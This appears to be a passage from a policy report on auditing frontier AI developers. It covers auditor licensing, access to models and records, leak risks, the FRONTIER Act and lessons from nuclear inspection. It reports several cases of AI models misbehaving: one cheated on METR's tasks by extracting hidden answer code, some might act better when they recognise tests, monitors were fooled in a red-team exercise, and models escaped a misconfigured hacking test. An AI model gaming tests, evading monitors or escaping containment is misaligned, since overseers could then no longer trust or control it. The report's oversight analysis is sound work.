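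A shortage of auditors could delay assessments and lead officials to license weak applicants. It would also give good auditors some protection from client pressure, because an IVO with a waiting list can replace a client it loses. As more IVOs enter the market, they will be more tempted to compete by being lenient. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report on IVOs would also cover how many there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others from entering the market. Congress should require the report to include how often developers change IVOs and whether they tend to do so after a critical assessment.

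### Building a profession

In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the British government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It decided to start with professionals because the technical standards needed for the other options were still developing. It promised to convene a group of experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an AI auditor needs, and set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These measures may increase the supply of auditors, but they do not require any frontier developer to hire one.

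International standards bodies have made more progress on accrediting firms. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify organisations against that standard. An accreditation body can therefore check whether a firm is competent to award the certificate. The certificate shows that a company has a suitable system for managing AI, but not that the company's models are harmless or that a well-funded thief could not steal the weights.

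California's SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have already had for similar purposes. Mondaq lists ISO 42001 audits among those that might count, though a company would have to compare the requirements and fill any gaps. Reusing an audit saves money where the requirements overlap, but the agency should insist on new tests for the security of model weights and for dangerous capabilities.

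Standards for those subjects will take longer, because researchers still disagree about how to measure the risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Until that changes, a licensing office could have applicants assess a mock company with weaknesses that officials had planted in its access controls, records and models, and reject any applicant that missed the serious ones. An applicant that passed might still miss dangers that nobody had thought to plant, but officials would have seen it find serious weaknesses before they trusted it with a developer's secrets.

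## Auditors' access to models, records and staff

A licensed auditor still needs access to the developer's models, records and staff. Today the developer usually decides what outsiders may see, and therefore which of its claims they can check. Wider access makes an audit more informative, but it also gives spies more people to bribe, trick or hack.

### What each kind of access can support

| What the auditor gets | A claim it can help to check | What it leaves open |
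|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | Safeguards stop ordinary customers from getting help with a pathogen | What a thief could do with the weights |
| A version without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability even when nothing restrains it | Whether the company uses a stronger model internally |
| The model's written reasoning, and records of its activity inside the company | The model earned its test scores honestly, and monitors catch its misbehaviour | Whether the written reasoning matches how the model reached its answers |
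| Weights and training data | Further training does not bring out a hidden ability | Whether anyone has copied the weights |
| Documents and logs | The company followed its own release procedure | Whether the records are complete |
| Interviews | Senior staff have the power to stop a release | Anything staff do not know or choose to hide |
| Observation of security practice | No employee can copy the weights alone | How dangerous the model is |

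To assess whether model weights could be stolen, an auditor needs to read documents, interview staff and inspect the security measures, because even thorough testing of the model doesn't show who can copy it.

Auditors seldom need their own copy of the weights, because they can query a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Direct access to the weights matters mainly for studying the model's internals and for training it further, as someone who stole the weights might. A developer can let auditors do both on its own computers.

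Outsiders can test open-weight models and train them further without the developer's permission, but they have no access to the developer's records, staff or unreleased models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of METR's model evaluations up to September 2026. The developer took part in all but three, which covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

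### What assessors received in 2026

METR often publishes the terms on which it works, so its reviews are a good record of what developers allow. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. METR had the most internal data for its November review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

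| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 risk report | Pace of Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release; published June 2026 | 11 February to 4 March 2026, after release | About 11 weeks, August to October 2026 |
| Material | The final model, a version without safeguards, and raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | The unredacted report, a draft internal review of it, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal data, including test scores for unreleased models; staff interviews |
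| Main finding | Probably not far beyond other leading models, though the measurements were unreliable | Risk "very low but not negligible" | Capabilities improving about twice as fast as a year earlier |
| Developer's control over publication | Approval required | General veto | Extensive redactions |

An auditor needs to see how a model reached its score as well as the score itself, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Counting its cheating attempts as failures produced a time horizon of about 11 hours, discarding them produced 71 hours, and counting them as successes produced more than 270 hours.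 METR trusted none of these figures, and its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals depended partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

In answering METR's written questions about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic revealed facts that its report had left out. Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had done a basic manual check of that 4%, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could carry out a secret task unnoticed, which meant the published score probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

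METR's two serious objections were that the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small staff survey. Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR published both versions of its review so readers can see what changed, and did the same in May for another part of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026).

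METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if customers had not already used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Auditors would not have this evidence for a model before its release, or for one that the company never sells.

### Access from inside the company

None of those three reviews tested whether a human thief could copy the weights. METR has come closer by testing internal monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, though monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's equivalent system and found several new weaknesses.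 A disloyal employee might be able to exploit some of the same weaknesses.

For the larger project described in the same progress report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and told it how they used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Tests of released models could not have supported that conclusion, because the conclusion depends on how each company monitors its own agents.

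Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. Krell has a point, since Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents at work in August. But six people can investigate a few important questions well, if they choose the questions themselves and say which areas they did not reach.

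### Permission to publish

An auditor with full access is of little use to the public if the company can suppress its report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

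Developers seem to have used these powers sparingly. In the Claude Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor point so that it revealed less about the model's training. Lucas Sato of METR has listed what OpenAI's review removed from an earlier evaluation, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of the assurances METR had asked for. Sato says none of these removals affected the conclusions.

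A company's veto over publication can distort the public record without anyone noticing, because a blocked report never appears. Readers who see ten favourable reviews can't tell whether an unfavourable eleventh was blocked. Anthropic reduced this problem in the Claude Opus 4.6 review by letting METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people would have asked why if no report had followed.

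Under the October arrangement, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's work. It can still remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture, but METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes this as the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. OpenAI has promised to bring in outside evaluators in a similar way. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company under commercial pressure could end them.

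### Access under the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would make access a legal duty, with different terms for the two kinds of auditor.

| | Compliance auditor | Independent verification organization (IVO) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | All materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same, on request |
| Limits the developer may impose | Security protocols, including bans on taking notes, copying or keeping material, and review only on its premises | "Reasonable" protocols, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
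| Disclosure of limits | No express duty | The report must describe any material limitation |

The compliance auditor's terms are too weak. Suppose Marlow AI, the imaginary developer, shows its auditor 60 records of copied weights on a screen in a locked room and forbids notes. The auditor must then write the report from memory, and an inspector who later asks what supported the opinion will find nothing on file. The auditor must state its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, but need not mention the ban on notes, so the public could not tell this audit from a much better one. Congress could fix this by applying the IVO's rules on tailoring and disclosure to both kinds of audit.

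The bill lets developers restrict compliance auditors to protect cybersecurity, national security and public safety, but it leaves these reasons out of the IVO's clause. Marlow could still protect its model weights, which are presumably a trade secret. But a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more infectious may not be a trade secret or business information, and Marlow would have good reason to stop an IVO from taking a copy off-site.

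An IVO must also keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years. Officials need these materials to check the IVO's work, but the materials would also attract thieves because they could describe a developer's weak points in one place. The regulations could let an IVO store them at the developer's site in a sealed system that the developer could not open or alter.

A very large developer that withheld access from an IVO could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. Such a company has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, an average of about $9 million a day, so it might decide that a short delay was worth the fine. The bill also lets prosecutors ask a court to order compliance, and a court order would be harder to ignore.

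The bill leaves publication and redaction to the developer and gives neither kind of auditor an express right to publish. Federal or participating state officials who think a redaction in an IVO's report is too broad can ask the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review it, but the bill does not give the IVO the same power.

### Auditors as a source of leaks

The damage from a leak depends on what the auditor holds. Suppose Marlow gives copies of its weights to five outside organisations, each with a 1% chance of losing them in a year. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If all five test the model on Marlow's servers instead, they create no extra copies. A thief could still hijack an auditor's account and use a version of the model without safeguards, perhaps collecting answers to train an imitation. But Marlow could cut off the thief's access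 by closing the account, which it couldn't do if the thief had the weights.

Auditors also remember what they learn. An IVO's staff may know which engineers can approve a copy and which alarms do not work, and a description of a training method could help a rival develop a similar model independently.

METR (2026) outlines how it protects such information. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its answers. Staff log in with physical security keys or similar devices, mostly from approved computers, and software monitors for unusual access. METR checks the backgrounds of new employees and has them practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns against saying that it lacks access to a particular model, because a series of such denials would reveal the one it does have.

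These precautions are sensible. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which means an outside firm examined the design of its security controls at one point in time. A Type II examination would also test whether the controls worked over several months. Neither examination would show that a small non-profit could resist a foreign intelligence service, which many developers probably can't do either. Secrecy inside METR also prevents colleagues outside the project from checking the evaluation.

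A tester's computers can be a security risk even if nobody steals anything. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that three Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, and they got out because an outside organisation's test environment was set up incorrectly, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. An auditor that asks for a model without safeguards therefore needs secure containment as well as discreet staff.

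### Ways to check without taking secrets away

**Working on the developer's premises** is already possible. Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes office space and company laptops. This keeps files under the developer's control, but it also lets the developer see whom the auditor meets and, if the developer monitors the laptops, which files the auditor opens. A dishonest company could use this information to work out what the auditor suspects. The bill could forbid developers to use security monitoring for that purpose, though violations would be hard to detect. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement.

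**Security clearances** are also available now, and some tests involving weapons need them. An American clearance requires a government sponsor, often takes months to obtain, and is generally open only to citizens. Requiring one would exclude many capable AI researchers. A government that can withdraw clearances also gains influence over auditors who might criticise its use of AI. A clearance is only a judgement that a person is trustworthy, and it can be wrong. Edward Snowden had one when he copied thousands of secret American intelligence files.

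**Isolated computers** range from a machine in a locked room to one with specialised chips. American courts have long let experts in software disputes read a company's source code on a computer with no internet connection, with strict limits on printing. An AI auditor could examine logs or run tests in the same way. The work is slower, and the auditor may not be able to use its usual tools.

A more advanced method, confidential computing, uses chips that encrypt data while processing it and produce a signed statement of what software they are running. The auditor could run secret test questions on the developer's secret model without either side seeing the other's material. This would also stop the developer from training its model on the questions. Suitable chips are on sale, but in 2025 academic researchers defeated several leading versions using cheap equipment and physical access to the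 server. Developers have that access to their own servers, so the method is ready for protecting secrets between parties that broadly trust each other, but is not yet secure enough to catch a developer determined to cheat.

**Cryptographic methods** can prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. The simplest uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. An auditor can watch Marlow calculate the hash of the model being tested, and later the hash of the model Marlow puts on sale. If the hashes match, the two files are identical. This check takes little computing power and can be used now, but the auditor must still confirm that Marlow's servers are running that file.

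With a zero-knowledge proof, Marlow could also prove that a particular answer came from the model with that hash, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes a lot of extra computation. In 2024 researchers needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which is far smaller than a frontier model, so the method is not ready for routine audits of one. Even if proofs took little computation, they would show only that Marlow ran the model correctly, not that the test was a good one or that Marlow had no other model.

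Brundage and colleagues also propose that an AI system summarise or analyse records too sensitive to share. Marlow's auditor could ask the system how often staff bypassed the approval rule and receive a number without reading anyone's messages. Companies could try this now for less important questions, but the auditor would have to trust the AI system, which might come from Marlow. It would help to use several different models and have people check a sample of the results, as METR advised Anthropic to do when scanning training exercises.

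### How much access is enough

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, supports outside assessment where appropriate, but argues in its report that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, with special protection for weights and training data, and should demonstrate good security beforehand. How much they see should depend on the task. Someone repeating a company's tests needs the model and the original methods, while someone reviewing the company's reasoning may need only documents. The Forum adds that few organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely, and that a detailed description of safeguards could help people defeat them.

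Much of this is right. A model far below any dangerous threshold does not justify giving auditors every file, and an auditor with poor security should not see weights or defences. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms. That comparison shows that confidential review is practical, but it understates the danger, because leaked sales figures mostly harm the client, whereas leaked weights could harm people everywhere.

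The harder problem is who decides what access is necessary. A developer that knows about a weakness can, whether sincerely or for convenience, treat the relevant records as outside the scope of the audit. The Forum's own report acknowledges that documents represent intended designs, which may differ from how a system operates, so there is reason to look beyond the documents a company selects. METR argues that future models might appear better behaved only because they have learned to evade monitoring, which nobody can rule out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

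Not all developers want narrow access. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote of METR's November review that reviewers form a clearer picture the more they can see. But thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow AI progress, which outsiders would need to judge the forecast.

Under a workable rule, the auditor would choose the records, models and staff it needs, and the developer would choose a secure way to provide them. If the developer thought a request went too far, an official with the right clearance could review the material and rule on the request within days. The auditor would report any refusal, even if it could not describe what the developer withheld.

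## Nuclear safety inspection and nuclear safeguards as precedents

Proposals for "an IAEA for AI" often merge nuclear safety inspection with nuclear safeguards. Safety inspectors check whether a plant may have an accident, while safeguards inspectors check whether a state is diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) treats these as separate risks of nuclear power. Plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and reactors produce waste that stays hazardous for thousands of years.

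A nuclear plant can meet safety standards but violate safeguards, or the reverse. For example, an enrichment plant with no safety problems may be supplying a bomb programme, and a reactor with all its uranium accounted for may be close to an accident.

| | Nuclear safety | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | The operator is careless or wrong | The government is cheating |
| Inspectors | A national regulator, and other operators | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
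| Legal basis | National law and a licence | A treaty and an agreement with the agency |
| Strongest response | The regulator shuts the plant | The agency's board reports the state to the UN Security Council |

A third task, nuclear security, is keeping thieves and saboteurs out. The IAEA advises on it, but each state is responsible for guarding its own material.

### Licences, resident inspectors and event reports

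A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. It has to submit a safety analysis of the design and site. The licence sets operating limits, such as how many backup pumps must be working while the reactor runs. A first operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. The operator is mainly responsible for safety, but the NRC can order changes or shut the plant down.

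The NRC also keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every plant. According to the NRC, they read the control room's logs, watch tests and repairs, check that the operator has fixed known problems, and hear safety concerns from staff. The program began as a trial in 1974. Its expansion sped up after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

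Inspectors who live near a plant for years may come to sympathise with the people who run it. The NRC therefore moves them after seven years at most, discourages them from socialising with plant employees, and makes them disclose existing relationships. Operators pay for most of the NRC's work through fees, but unlike a company hiring a financial auditor, they cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors.

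Operators must also report events, even when nobody is hurt. Under the NRC's long-standing rules, an operator has one hour to report an emergency and four or eight hours to report many lesser events, such as an automatic shutdown or the failure of a safety system. The operator must then submit a written analysis of the causes within 60 days. By contrast, most kinds of incident in California's AI law require actual harm.

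In May 2025, President Trump ordered a comprehensive review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations to reduce barriers to new reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025*. The NRC reports that it has since cut its estimates of licensing time by roughly 40% and staff hours by roughly 35% while still meeting safety standards. It is too early to know whether the faster reviews catch as many problems.

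### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers repairing cracked tubes at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* attributes the discovery to chance. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from the tubes and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

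The NRC's inspectors had been at the plant throughout. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit office, explains why they did not prevent the damage. The inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but did not know that these could be signs of a serious problem. They therefore did not fully report them to colleagues, some of whom might have understood. The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" during the years when the corrosion was probably growing, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

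The NRC then had a chance to find the damage sooner. After another plant found cracked tubes, it asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency compromised on a mid-February shutdown. It had no guidance specific to such a decision and did not explain its reasoning for more than a year. It underestimated the risk, and even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted.

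The operator's reports were also unreliable. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid and past inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC set up a task force that made 51 recommendations. Senior NRC managers endorsed all but two, according to the agency's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page.

### Confidential reviews by other operators

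After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies recognised that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to which every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the US belongs. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, examine a site and give it an overall numerical score. NRC inspectors check compliance with federal rules, while INPO judges plants against its own standards of excellence, which often go further.

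INPO keeps its reports confidential because it thinks plant staff would otherwise speak less frankly. Members still have strong reasons to act on the reports. According to Claims Journal (2010), chief executives must attend a meeting on the evaluations, and those with weak plants have to answer for the plants' performance. The chairman of one power company told the publication that he always had a clear idea of what was happening at his nuclear plant, but a less clear idea of what was happening at two of his coal-fired units.

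Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) have authorised it to give its reports to their shared insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the results affect their premiums. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO must also make sure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learns of violations of federal rules if the company does not report them.

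INPO credits this system, together with the industry's own commitment, with large improvements over 45 years. The NRC inspected the same plants throughout, so the record cannot show how much INPO contributed. One case suggests that private pressure works best when a regulator backs it up. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's chairman and president both left.

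The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded by operators in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, does similar work around the world. WANO aims to review each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. A good plant can decline in four years, so WANO now also collects about 60 indicators every quarter from more than 400 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. A growing maintenance backlog, for example, can be an early sign of trouble.

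Keeping review results confidential disadvantages newcomers as well as the public. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) notes that companies building their first plant cannot use its database of review results until they join WANO. The IAEA, which also reviews how plants operate, shares many of its results with people in the nuclear industry on request.

### Governments that question one another

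Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, governments review one another's safety reports. Every three years or so, each member describes how it regulates its nuclear plants. The others send written questions, and groups of countries then discuss the reports in Vienna.

Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety take much of its review process seriously. Before the April 2026 meeting they asked 5,481 written questions, and all but 79 were answered, according to the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026). But 13 of the 98 members submitted no report, and 33 asked no questions. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, which makes the missing reports less of a problem. A more serious weakness is that different groups of countries used different methods to evaluate the reports.

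The convention provides for no inspections or penalties, so its members depend on one another to report honestly. They may also disagree about who should report. At the 2026 meeting, Russia tried to report on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces had seized in 2022. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) objected that only Ukraine was entitled to do so. But Ukraine could not effectively regulate the plant, so neither government could offer a report that everyone would accept.

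### How safeguards check a state

Safeguards inspectors have to assume that a plant's operator, its national regulator and its government may all be working together to deceive them. They compare the state's declaration of its nuclear material with the records and stocks at each site. The state must also declare the design of each facility, which helps inspectors decide where to measure.

If nuclear material stays in solid units, such as fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them, read their serial numbers and test whether they are genuine. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record any movement, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. Inspectors carry out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

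The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes several ways a state can try to defeat these checks, including replacing fuel with dummies, falsifying records, tampering with cameras and obstructing inspectors. A state might also borrow material from another facility until the inspectors leave, so checking one site at a time can be misleading.

Two measures help the agency decide how thoroughly and how often to inspect. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. "Conversion time" is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. It is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, so inspectors have much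 less time to detect missing metal.

### Balancing the books

Counting units does not work in a plant that processes nuclear material as powder or liquid. Inspectors there use a balance, as an accountant would for cash:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

An imaginary plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 54 kg. The material unaccounted for is 50 + 800 − 790 − 54 = 6 kg.

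The 6 kg gap could have arisen without theft, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement is slightly wrong. For plants of this kind, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation). If the 1% applies to the year's receipts, the uncertainty is 8 kg. A gap of 6 kg is therefore unremarkable, but the uncertainty is as large as one significant quantity.

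Suppose inspectors raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 13 kg, which would give a false alarm about once in 20 years. If the state took 8 kg, the gap would exceed 13 kg only about one time in four. At a plant a tenth of the size, the expected error would be 0.8 kg, and the same theft would be easy to detect.

In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than calculations had predicted, equal to about 25 significant quantities. Officials attributed most of the difference to plutonium in waste and to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Nobody found evidence of diversion, but the material balance alone could not rule it out. At large plants like Tokai, the agency also uses cameras and seals, and it can ask for more frequent balances. These reveal a sudden large theft much sooner but are less effective against a state that takes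 a little at a time.

### Iraq and the limits of a declaration

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and through the 1980s IAEA inspectors found its declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency far wider powers to search the country. Within months, inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. It relied mainly on huge electromagnetic machines of a kind that the American bomb project had used in the 1940s and that most experts considered obsolete. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying some of the machines away.

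Part of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. They checked the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material and had no routine access to the others. They had established that Iraq's declaration was correct (the listed material was there), but not that it was complete. The agency could legally request special inspections elsewhere, but it had not used this right to look for secret sites and had little information about where to look.

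In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to test completeness as well as correctness. North Korea had just shown that physical evidence could help. It had declared that it separated plutonium only once, but samples from its equipment pointed to several occasions. Both cases influenced the Model Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also report on:

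- uranium mines
- fuel-cycle research, even if it uses no nuclear material
- factories that make key equipment, such as parts for enrichment centrifuges
- exports of specialised equipment
- all the buildings on a nuclear site

Inspectors can usually visit these places on 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there within two hours. They can also wipe surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory, where tiny particles of enriched uranium can reveal work that a state has tried to hide.

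The protocol is voluntary, but the agency can conclude more about countries that accept it. For 2021 it judged that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace. In another 60 that had accepted the protocol, it was still checking for undeclared material or activity. For 45 countries without the protocol, it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

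The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept much less inspection than its other members. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks material only in selected facilities in these states, and their agreements allow them to withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, are both in this group, so nuclear safeguards provide little experience of intrusive inspection in either country.

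### Managed access

An inspector who can enter any building may see things unrelated to the inspection. The Additional Protocol therefore lets a state request managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits, to protect trade secrets, safety, physical security, or knowledge that would help others build weapons. The state might cover a machine, switch off screens, lead inspectors along an agreed route, or let them use an instrument that gives only a yes-or-no result. The limits must still allow the agency to obtain credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

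Older safeguards agreements contained a version of this idea. To protect a commercially sensitive process step, a state can ask the agency to draw a separate accounting boundary around it. Inspectors then measure what goes in and comes out, without studying how the step works.

In 2004, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design. After months of dispute, it agreed with the IAEA to keep the machines covered but let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves around them. This could work because the inspectors needed to track the uranium, which they could do without seeing how the centrifuges were designed.

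### What safety inspection offers AI auditors

Auditing an AI developer is most like nuclear safety inspection. In both, a national authority or a body it has approved examines a known company that is mainly responsible for its own safety. The six METR employees with internal access at Anthropic somewhat resemble resident inspectors, although Anthropic invited them and can end the arrangement.

The Davis-Besse case suggests that placing more auditors inside companies will not be enough. Inspectors at the nuclear plant saw the boric acid but did not know what it meant. Similarly, the OpenAI staff who led the rebuild of a software service did not know that another team had seen agents using it as a message board. In both cases, information did not reach the people who needed it. Embedded auditors should therefore send unexplained findings to a central team that sees reports from every developer.

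The "good performer" rating also shows that a regulator's trust can be misplaced. A regulator with few auditors will want to send them to the developers it trusts least. This is sensible only if its opinion is right, so every developer should also face some random checks, whatever its reputation. Officials should also decide in advance which findings would stop a release, and write down their reasons whenever they let a developer miss a deadline. The NRC did neither at Davis-Besse, and investigators later could not judge whether its decision had been reasonable.

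Nuclear regulators have better tools for estimating risk than AI auditors do. They can combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes to estimate the probability of a core meltdown, but the estimate for the Davis-Besse reactor was still badly wrong. AI auditors weighing benefits against risk under the FRONTIER Act would have no comparable record of failures, so they should put less trust in any single estimate.

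INPO's peer review is an attractive model because people at other AI developers are well qualified to spot a weak safeguard. But most American power companies served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they lost little by letting one another's engineers in. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a reviewer from a rival could learn how to build the next model. Peer review would be easier for the security of model weights than for training methods, because reviewers could examine access controls without seeing much research. AI developers also lack a shared insurer that bases its premiums on the reviews. Confidential peer review could supplement audits, but Peach Bottom is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

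Since 2005, American law has required the NRC to stage mock attacks on nuclear power plants at least every three years. A similar rule for AI would require regular attempts to steal a developer's weights, with the results going to officials.

An AI inspectorate may also struggle to match industry pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that IAEA and chemical-weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also say that the inspection procedures in the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A chemical inspector can test for a banned substance such as sarin, but an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous when the same computers may train medical models and cyberweapons.

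### What safeguards offer checks on states

Nuclear safeguards are the better precedent when one government doubts another, and the most important lesson then comes from Iraq. Even perfect audits of every declared developer would not uncover a secret government project, just as perfect accounts of the nuclear material at Tuwaitha did not uncover the undeclared work in the buildings next door. A state could also move its most dangerous work from an audited company to a military laboratory. An agreement between states would need some way to look for undeclared activity as well as check declarations.

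Managed access would be harder to arrange for AI than for uranium enrichment. Brazil could hide its centrifuges from inspectors and still show where the uranium went. An inspector who wants to know whether a model can design a pathogen, or how a state trained it, may need to examine what the state wants to keep secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance* and regard it as the central political challenge for some agreements.

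The IAEA's rule on managed access could still improve domestic audits. The rule allows limits on what inspectors see only if they can still reach a credible conclusion. The FRONTIER Act lets developers ban compliance auditors from taking notes. Such a ban would probably not meet this standard unless the developer offered another way to preserve the evidence.

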